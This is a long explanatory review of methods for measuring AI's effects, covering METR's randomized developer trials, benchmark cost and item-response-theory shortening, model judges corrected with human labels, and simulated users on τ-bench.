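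Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split large ones into pieces of two hours or less. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The treatment was therefore permission to use the AI tools available in those months, not the use of a particular model. Developers recorded their screens, reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour.

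The trial randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer served as their own comparison. Fixing the list of tasks in advance also made the outcome measure harder to inflate. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submissions, which can rise with AI use even when no more work gets done. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might well have reported a large gain.

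Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for that using the developers' forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists who saw the design predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

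The recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well, which fits their remarks that AI helped most with unfamiliar work.

Most of the problems described above appeared in this trial on a small scale. Reviewers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and the no-AI condition still allowed search engines, some of which use AI. In about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings, the developer did not use AI. Several participants said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was sensible, although their results did not differ clearly from the others'. Spillovers could also occur between one person's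 tasks. One developer learned from Cursor about an unfamiliar testing function in his own project, and he would have kept that knowledge for later tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. This makes inexperience with that editor a less likely explanation, but much longer practice could still bring gains.

The evidence for a slowdown is moderate, because the study had only 16 developers and its interval barely excludes zero. The evidence against the forecasts is much stronger, since even the favourable end of the interval is far from a 20% saving. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

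### METR's trial in late 2025

To follow the change over time, METR started a larger trial in August 2025, again assigning each task at random to AI or no AI. Its 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the earlier trial, and the 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

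METR thinks it likely that AI became more helpful to developers, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement because the comparison group had begun to disappear. Taken alone, the figures for the returning developers suggest that AI went from hindering them to helping them within a year.

More developers refused to take part, since participation meant doing about half of their submitted work without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Among participants, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse, though METR attributes them mainly to higher expectations of AI.

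Developers had also held tasks back in the early-2025 trial, though on a smaller scale than in late 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to describe neatly. Becker and colleagues had noted that heavy users of AI might be less willing to join the trial.

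Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Abandoned tasks are missing only from the no-AI group, whereas tasks withheld before the coin toss are missing from both groups, so the comparison stays fair for the tasks that remain. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the no-AI group's average completion time will be too low, and AI will look less useful than it is.

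By late 2025, task times had become hard to record because many developers used agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and worked on something else in the meantime. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving instructions, lets the agent run for an hour and spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took 15 minutes of her attention and 75 minutes on the clock. If she would have needed 60 minutes by hand, AI saved three quarters of her working time but added a quarter to the elapsed time. If she runs several agents at once, she may not be able to work out either figure afterwards.

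### How withheld tasks hide the benefit

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. With AI, the six take nine hours each and the four take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a true saving of 38%. Now suppose the developer withholds some of the tasks on which AI helps most.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
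|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | 38% |
| Eight (two with large savings withheld) | 80 | 58 | 27.5% |
| Six (all four with large savings withheld) | 60 | 54 | 10% |

The measurement is correct in every row for the tasks submitted. The error comes from applying it to all of the developer's work, and recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

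Researchers could limit the error if they knew how much work was missing. If a share *w* of the work is withheld, the trial measures a saving of *m* on the rest, and the unknown saving on the withheld part is *s*, then

true saving = (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × *s*

In the last row, *w* is 40% and *m* is 10%. If AI at worst saves no time on the withheld tasks and at best does them instantly, the true saving is between 6% and 46%, which is too wide a range to settle much. METR's figure of 30% to 50% can't be used for *w* because it is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of work they withheld. Researchers could estimate *w* with little extra effort by asking participants to log every task they withhold and estimate its length.

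METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true saving. This assumes that developers withheld the tasks on which AI helped most, which is open to doubt because similar developers badly misjudged AI's benefit in early 2025. But developers could misjudge the average benefit and still rank their tasks in roughly the right order, and only the ranking matters here. The estimates are therefore probably too low, though by how much is unknown.

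Another bias can exaggerate the benefit of AI, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst might build a dashboard in one hour with AI that would have taken twenty by hand, though she would never have spent more than two hours on it. Counting 19 hours saved exaggerates what she gained. METR (2026) argues that the gain in the value of someone's work should lie between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, which is smaller, and the speed-up on the tasks they do now, which is larger. Some participants in the late-2025 trial said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. The time saved on such tasks could overstate the gain in value, even while withheld tasks lead the trial to underestimate the time saved.

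### Measuring without a comparison group

METR said it was working on a new design, but it does not appear to have published a redesigned developer trial by early November 2026. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, said that developers' preference for AI had "precluded conducting an RCT" (randomised controlled trial). METR has published other kinds of evidence, each using a substitute for the missing outcome without AI, *Y*ᵢ(0).

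Without a comparison group, a survey can ask people to imagine working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the earlier trial.

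Kwa uses an economic model instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard production function implies that her total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But the amount of useful code may have grown less than eightfold. In the early-2025 trial, ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. When Kwa corrects for this using a middle value of 1.83, his more detailed model gives a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1. He still thinks a figure above 2 is likely, but says others at METR disagree.

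The company's own past can also serve as the comparison. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The comparison's weak point is its assumption that the old pace would otherwise have continued. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. In informal polls, employees' estimates of the speedup reached 12 times. METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company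 faster by the same factor.

These methods are still practical because none of them requires anyone to give up AI. But their results depend on a guess about work without AI, which a trial would have measured.

### What the remedies cost

Fixing the model version is the best way to protect intervention fidelity. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted AI companies to guarantee a version for the length of a study and to label changes to system settings as well as to the model. A fixed version makes a study somewhat less realistic but doesn't reduce its statistical power. It also doesn't suit every research question. METR wanted to know how developers fared with the tools they would choose themselves, so freezing those tools would have changed the treatment. In such a study, researchers can record which versions people used and have everyone start at the same time.

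If a trial randomises people instead of tasks, each developer can use AI for everything or for nothing, so nobody has a reason to hold back a particular task for fear that it will be assigned to the no-AI condition. METR notes that more people would refuse to take part, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely, and that the trial would lose power. The loss of power can be large. In the late-2025 trial each developer contributed about 14 tasks. Suppose the variance in average speed between developers is one tenth of the variance among one developer's own tasks, and AI helps everyone equally. Randomising tasks cancels the differences between developers, while randomising people leaves them in. The variance of the estimate then rises by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, and METR would need about 137 developers to match the precision of 57.

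With fixed tasks, the researchers choose the work, so participants can't withhold any of it. Statistical power may even improve, since everyone does the same thing. But fixed tasks are less realistic. Becker and colleagues had rejected this design because such tasks tend to be self-contained and need little knowledge of a particular project. In one earlier trial they cite, developers wrote a very basic web server and were 56% faster with AI, but the models' training data probably included many similar programs. A compromise would be to draw tasks at random from a project's list of open problems. Developers would then work on familiar code without choosing their tasks, although they could still decline to join the trial.

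Restricted devices, like those Hong and colleagues issued in their biology trial, deal with control-arm contamination. They work when people come to a supervised room for a few hours, but are far less practical for programmers working at home on their own machines for months. A developer without her usual software may also be slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

A cheaper option is an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to forbidden AI use without penalty and the researchers exclude their data. But if the people who turned to AI were those struggling most, excluding them makes the control group look more capable than it was. It is usually safer to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group and use the confessions to correct the estimate. Suppose 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group used AI, and success rates differ by 6 percentage points. If assignment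 to the treatment group affected success only through AI use, and made nobody less likely to use AI, the effect on people whose use depended on their assignment is 6 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 10 points. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the correction doesn't restore the lost statistical power, and it fails if people don't confess.

Only higher pay and shorter studies directly address people's refusal to take part. METR is considering brief, intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. If the late-2025 tasks averaged two hours, as the earlier ones did, restoring the old pay rate would have added roughly $160,000. The higher rate might bring back people who stayed away because of pay, but perhaps not those who expect AI to do in two hours what would take them twenty. A short study also reveals less about how people reorganise their work around AI over months.

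When researchers cannot afford to pay enough people to work without AI, they can still compare a new tool with last year's. Many people who refuse to give up AI might accept an older version for a few weeks, and a firm deciding whether to upgrade needs that comparison. The tool's provider must keep the older version running, and the trial needs a larger sample because the difference between two AI tools is usually smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. The comparison cannot show how much AI as a whole adds to people's work.

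## Shorter tests: choosing the most informative questions

Automated benchmarks need no volunteers or comparison group, but they are no longer cheap, mainly because of the growing use of agents. An agent may read files, run commands and retry many times on a single task, and AI companies charge for all the text their models read and write. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each, even though the team ran each combination of model and harness only once. A harness is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, limits and scoring code.

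*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) put the median cost of running one agent on seven of these benchmarks at roughly $800. One agent cost $2,829 to run on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32. A single pass through the full version with a leading model costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).

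Testing the newest models is getting more expensive, even though matching last year's scores is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text models processed on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and produce much longer chains of reasoning. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold.

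### How exams get shorter

Exam boards faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. A paper exam for candidates of all levels must include questions that are too easy for some and too hard for others, so each candidate spends time on questions whose outcome was never in doubt. Item response theory identifies those questions. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

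*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. Psychometricians estimate *a* and *b* from the answers of earlier test-takers, a step called calibration. They usually place θ = 0 at the average ability of that group and use its standard deviation as the unit, so θ = 3 means three standard deviations above average. For multiple-choice tests, a third parameter can allow for lucky guesses.

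Calibration also helps find faulty items. If *a* is negative, weaker test-takers do better on the item than stronger ones, which often means the stored answer is wrong. In a reading benchmark, the item with the most negative *a* contained an annotation error.

The information in an item is how much it contributes to the precision of the ability estimate:

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of θ is approximately one divided by the square root of that sum. If every item has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a system at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, so each item provides 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information. Sixteen items provide 9 units, for a standard error of about 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

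A system at θ = 3 answers each item correctly 98.9% of the time. Each item therefore provides only about 0.0244 units of information, and reaching the same precision takes about 368 items. On the 16-item test, this system has an 84% chance of a perfect score and a stronger one at θ = 4 has a 96% chance, so most of the time the two would get identical marks. Saturated benchmarks, on which the leading systems score near the maximum, have this problem. Adding questions of the same difficulty improves precision very slowly, whereas 16 items with *b* = 3 would bring the standard error for the system at θ = 3 back to 0.33.

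An adaptive test uses these formulas to choose items while the test is running:

1. The software starts with an item of medium difficulty, because it has no answers to go on yet.
2. After each answer, it estimates θ again from all the answers so far. If they are all correct, the likeliest value of θ is infinite, so the calculation also includes a prior assumption about which abilities are plausible.
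3. From the unused items, it picks the one with the most information at the new estimate. With equal discrimination, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
4. The test ends when the standard error falls below a target, such as 0.33, or when it reaches a maximum length.

Exams such as the GRE and TOEFL use adaptive methods. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that AI evaluators should use them too, since a model that keeps failing hard items does not need to attempt even harder ones. But an adaptive test cannot choose the next item until it has the result of the last one. Kapoor and colleagues cut the running time of their benchmarks from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and an adaptive test of a single agent cannot be run in parallel this way. A short, fixed list of items avoids the delay because the items can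 all run at once.

### Short versions of AI benchmarks

Researchers in language technology considered these ideas before ChatGPT. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) cites a 2016 proposal to analyse test items with psychometric models and a 2021 proposal to apply item response theory to leaderboards. In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues published tinyBenchmarks, which used 100 items in place of the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. They estimated each item's parameters from earlier models' answers, grouped items with similar parameters and kept one from each group. A new model's answers to the selected items give an estimate of θ, and the formula for *P* then predicts its results on the rest.

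Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, compared this method with several others on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard of 448 models. They calibrated each method on 30 models, kept 10% of the items and predicted the full scores of other models. The item-response method had a typical error of 2.35 percentage points. The best method, with a typical error of 1.93 points, uses regression instead of item response theory. It selects items that are closely related to the full score but overlap little with one another, then predicts the full score from them.

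Choosing 10% of the items at random and averaging the answers gave an error of 3.54 points. This is the fairest comparison because random choice needs no calibration. By the usual sampling formula, a random 20% of the items would match the item-response method, and a random 27% would match the regression. Careful selection therefore cuts the number of items by a factor of about two or three. The rest of the tenfold reduction comes from accepting a few points of error, which doesn't require psychometrics.

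Agent benchmarks offer less room for cuts because many have only 50 to 300 tasks. Based on item response theory, Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. *P*(1 − *P*) is greatest at 50% and still has 84% of its maximum at 30% and 70%. On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six with cost data, it would save about $450 per agent from a median bill of roughly $720.

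The shorter tests ranked agents much as the full ones did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.95 for agents left out of the selection and 0.93 for agents with an unfamiliar harness. Even 0.93 is a good result, but these figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. If every agent had succeeded or failed purely by chance, keeping 37% of the tasks, as the rule did overall, would still give a correlation of about 0.6.

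Ndzomga's rule did not work on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Only four of its 65 tasks fell within the range, and the correlation was 0.74. Predicted scores were also less dependable than predicted rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, they accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among agents left out of the selection, but only 65% when the harness was new.

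### Too few test-takers, and too many relatives

Exam boards calibrate items on hundreds or thousands of candidates. AI evaluators have far fewer systems, because each must first take the full, expensive test. The agent benchmarks in Ndzomga's study had between 13 and 101 agents. His rule needs only a pass rate for each task, and he estimates that five to ten full runs are enough to start using it and about 15 to make the selection stable. Bowyer and colleagues found that metabench, which relies more heavily on fitted item parameters, performed poorly in their comparison because it needs many models.

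*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. It estimated item difficulties from just 12 models, and leaving out any one of them barely changed the estimates. This is a weak test, since each repeat uses 11 of the same 12 models. If six of 12 models pass an item, the pass rate among similar models could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. That range is too wide for an adaptive test, which has to match each item's difficulty to the system's ability.

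A large group of models may provide less information than its size suggests. Calibration treats test-takers as independent, but many language models are variants of one another or were trained on much of the same text. On the leaderboard that Bowyer and colleagues used, up to 59 of the 448 models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. If the results of any two Qwen models on an item had a correlation of 0.5, the whole family would provide about as much information on the item's difficulty as two unrelated models.

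In practice, a calibration needs to work for model families it has never included. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of five families in turn and predicting its members' scores on six benchmarks. The item-response method's error rose from 2.33 to 2.61 points, while the regression's hardly changed (1.90 to 1.92). Relatedness among models thus makes a calibration less precise than it appears, but an unfamiliar family does not by itself cause large errors.

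### Whether one ability is enough

The two-parameter model assigns each system a single θ, so a system that is strong in law and weak in chemistry can get the same θ as one with the opposite profile. Bowyer and colleagues tried versions with one, five and ten abilities, and the one-ability version usually predicted best. But they were predicting the total score on a benchmark, which is a single number, so the result does not show that the systems have only one ability. A hospital or a law firm also needs to know how well a system performs in its own field.

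The tasks within some benchmarks have little in common. In Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was only 0.03. The total score over many such tasks can still be consistent. By the standard formula, all 300 tasks together have a reliability of about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a random 95 of them, the number that Ndzomga's rule keeps, would have a reliability of only about 0.75. The tasks the rule selects should do better than random ones, but shortening a test this varied reduces its reliability more than shortening a uniform one.

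*Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates several narrower mathematical abilities for each of 41 models and uses them to predict answers to new questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher chance of success to the first more than 81% of the time within a benchmark, and 77% to 81% of the time across benchmarks. Standard item response theory did so 50% of the time, which is the level of chance. However, the comparison assumed that all new questions were identical, so a method with a single ability could not distinguish between them. The study shows that ability profiles can be useful, but not how much they improve on a well-calibrated single score.

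### When new models outgrow the calibration

An exam board can use the same calibration for years because next year's candidates will be about as able as this year's. But AI evaluators often want to test a system because it may be better than anything before it. To measure how the methods perform in that case, Bowyer and colleagues calibrated them on 30 models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and predicted the scores of the top 30%, again with 10% of the items.

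| Method | Typical error with similar models (points) | Typical error with stronger models (points) | Pairs in the right order, similar models | Pairs in the right order, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items with regression | 1.93 | 11.36 | 92% | 76% |
| Item response theory | 2.35 | 4.28 | 90% | 87% |
| Random items, simple average | 3.54 | 3.82 | 88% | 88% |
| Random items with a statistical correction | 3.02 | 3.57 | 88% | 88% |

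The regression went from being the best method to being three times as bad as random choice. It relies mostly on items of medium difficulty for the calibration models, and stronger models pass nearly all of those, as in the worked example. It probably underestimated the stronger models' scores, because it tends to score the best models too low even when the calibration group includes equally good models. The regression can fail even without a wide gap in ability. Its error was still 8.6 points when the calibration models came from the weaker 70%, right up to the level of the models tested.

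The item-response method did much better, perhaps because its items cover a wider range of difficulty, but it too lost its advantage over random choice. Even after paying for calibration, an evaluator would have got a slightly less accurate result than by choosing questions at random.

In the correction in the last row of the table, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the new model first answers a random sample of items. A regression fitted to these answers relates the model's results to those of older models, then predicts its results on the whole benchmark. For example, a model might score 80% on a random tenth of the items. If the regression predicts 70% for those items and 66% for the other nine tenths, the unasked items seem to be four points harder, and the estimate becomes 80 − 0.9 × 4 = 76.4%. The estimate stays the same if the regression is ten points too low throughout,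 because only the difference between its two predictions matters. The method is therefore a sensible default for a new leading system, although its error is larger than the best methods achieve with familiar models.

Bowyer and colleagues reply that most testing does not involve such leaps. A developer may want to run dozens of benchmarks on successive versions of a model during training, and those versions resemble models that already have full results. They advise against using the selected items for models much better or worse than the calibration group. This is a fair defence of using the method for a developer's routine checks, but it does not cover the leaps that matter most to a government deciding whether a new system needs closer supervision.

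Ndzomga argues that users of leaderboards mainly need rankings, which are more reliable than scores. He adds that full scores are themselves misleading, citing research that found flawed tasks or scoring in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. But a company that must act when a system crosses a fixed threshold needs a score, and flaws in the full test do not justify adding a further error that grows as models improve. Rankings can also be wrong, as when the regression put about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order with stronger models. Ndzomga also found that the quality of his selection declined over three and a half months as new agents arrived on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He recommends occasional full runs, especially after a large jump in ability, and a new selection if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

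Adaptive testing chooses items to suit each system, which avoids wasting questions on tasks the system is certain to pass. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes a method that also chooses the calibration models for each system, preferring those whose answers resemble the system's own. Both approaches need a supply of suitable items and calibration models. A system with ability θ = 3 needs items with difficulty *b* near 3, but if no earlier model has solved an item, its difficulty could be 3 or 6, or the item could be broken. Human exams rarely have this problem, because some candidates can usually answer even the hardest questions. In AI testing, existing systems provide the least information about the difficulty of the items that would be most useful for testing the next system.

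Evaluators can also save money while keeping every task, including the hard ones that matter most for strong systems. *EarlyEval* trains a program to predict from an agent's first steps whether the agent will succeed, and stops the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. In tests on three agent benchmarks, each time with one agent left out of the training data, this substantially reduced the number of steps while largely preserving success rates and rankings. But the predictor learns from earlier agents, so it may stop a new agent too soon if that agent can recover from mistakes that earlier ones could not.

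## Replacing human raters and participants with models

A shorter test still has to be marked. Software can check an arithmetic answer but not an attack plan, so Amazon's study needed 67 specialists. Evaluators increasingly give such marking to language models. They also use models in place of human participants, to play the customer in tests of customer-service agents and to answer questionnaires instead of survey samples. Models differ from people in different ways in each role, so evidence that they work well in one is weak evidence that they work well in the others.

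### Model judges

A model judge scores outputs in place of a human rater. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as a model that takes an output and some context, such as the original question and a marking guide, and returns a verdict. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), describes two common kinds of verdict. The judge can pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, or it can score a single answer. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Scoring answers individually avoids this growth, but the scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when evaluators switch to another judge.

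Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Dhar and colleagues collected decades of complaints about them, including inconsistent criteria and results that depend on the rating scale. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, relies on expert ratings. A second panel would give somewhat different scores, and once the original experts are no longer available, nobody can rate a new model on quite the same terms.

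*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings with human ratings on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' flight bookings and shop orders. Paid participants played the customer in 165 tasks, with three different people doing each task, and then rated their conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, a gap of 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. Its scores for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than theirs. Part of the gap may exist because the participants had to go through the conversations themselves, while the model only read them.

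The benchmark's own scoring code, which checks whether the database ends up in the right state, matched the participants' judgments no better. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those that passed. The code could still be right, because a customer may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order, but auditors have also found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Before replacing human raters, evaluators have to decide whether they want to measure the customer's opinion or whether the agent did the task correctly.

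Model judges differ from human raters in some well-known ways. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites research in which model judges favoured their own outputs, longer answers and answers containing lists, and were influenced by the order of the options. Evaluators can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. But they are unlikely to think of every bias in advance, and a judge that usually agrees with human raters may still have a serious one.

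Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. It therefore gives model A 95 and model B 85, which puts them in the wrong order even though 80% of its marks are right. Dorner and colleagues show that, if evaluators know only how often the judge's marks are right, that rate would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order for models one or two points apart.

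### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Evaluators can remove a judge's bias without knowing its cause. In prediction-powered inference, human raters label a small random sample of the cases and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate of the pass rate is

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled cases

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Say that people label 200 cases and the judge scores 10,000 others, passing 50.4% of them. Among the 200, the judge passes 11 cases that the human raters fail and fails 9 that they pass. The differences add up to −2, an average of −1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 49.4%.

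The squared standard error of this estimate is

Var(judge) ÷ *N* + Var(human − judge) ÷ *n*

where *N* is the number of cases in the large set and *n* the number of human labels. Assume a true pass rate of 50% and a judge that errs in 10% of cases, half of them wrong passes and half wrong fails. Human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 200), or 3.5 points. The human-minus-judge difference is +1 or −1 in one case in ten and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The corrected estimate has a squared standard error of 0.25 ÷ 10,000 + 0.10 ÷ 200 = 0.000525, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Without the judge, evaluators would need 0.25 ÷ 0.000525 ≈ 476 human labels to do as well.

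If a label costs $5 and a verdict costs one cent (illustrative prices), the 200 labels and the verdicts together cost about $1,100, while the 476 labels would cost $2,380. Buying more verdicts hardly helps, because almost all the remaining error comes from the small labelled sample. Even with unlimited verdicts, this correction would only make the 200 labels as precise as 500. Each new system also needs its own human labels, because a judge may score one system too high and another too low.

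### Why the correction helps least with the best models

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. They measure the judge's accuracy by how often its verdict matches the human label, and the tested model's accuracy by its pass rate. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the model's, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. The result applies to pass-or-fail scores and labels drawn at random.

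In the worked example, 200 labels were as informative as 476, which is more than this limit allows. The limit does not apply there because the judge is right in 90% of cases while the model passes only 50%. In the following table, the judge stays the same, with 5% wrong passes and 5% wrong fails, and only the model changes. The weighted version of the method relies on the judge only to the extent that its verdicts correlate with the human labels.

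| Model's true pass rate | Standard error, 200 labels alone (points) | Standard error with simple correction (points) | Labels' worth with simple correction | Labels' worth with weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 476 | 537 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 2.3 | 361 | 423 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 177 | 248 |

For the model that passes 90% of cases, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge. This model fails 10% of the time and the judge errs 10% of the time, so half of the judge's fail verdicts are wrong. The weighted version still helps, but it saves only about a fifth of the labels. If the correlation between verdicts and labels is ρ, adding the judge's verdicts to *n* labels gives at most the precision of *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels alone. The correlation is 0.8 in the first row and 0.44 in the last, even though the judge's error rate is the same.

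For an ordinary product built on a cheap model, evaluators can use a stronger model as the judge. There may be no stronger model to judge a new leading model, yet these are the models whose results developers and governments most want to know and for which expert labels cost most. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as judge saved more than half the labels only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the proof depends on the relative accuracy of the judge and the model being judged, so it applies equally to newer models.

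Evaluators have legitimate ways around the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles, and 200 labels could be worth up to 800. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that can run a program may catch a bug it would have made itself when writing the code. Letting the judge express confidence instead of only pass or fail also raised the savings in Dorner and colleagues' tests, though they stayed below half for models close to the judge's level. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds bounds on the judge's rates of wrong passes and wrong fails into the estimate. These bounds add information, but evaluators need evidence that they hold for an untested model.

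### Simulated users

In a conversation test, the user's messages determine what the agent has to handle. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It receives a written goal with constraints, such as booking a flight within a budget, and writes the customer's messages until the conversation ends. The test produces a transcript and a pass or fail for the agent.

Zhou and colleagues replaced this simulated customer with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0%. A person might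 start by giving a first name and asking for help with a return, whereas a simulator tends to supply the full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent never has to ask for them.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator. With four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, the agent succeeded less often than with human users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. They also rewrote one simulator's instructions in light of their findings. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

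The average success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, selected 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. This selection made the average simulated success rate 50%. The average with participants from the United States was close, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

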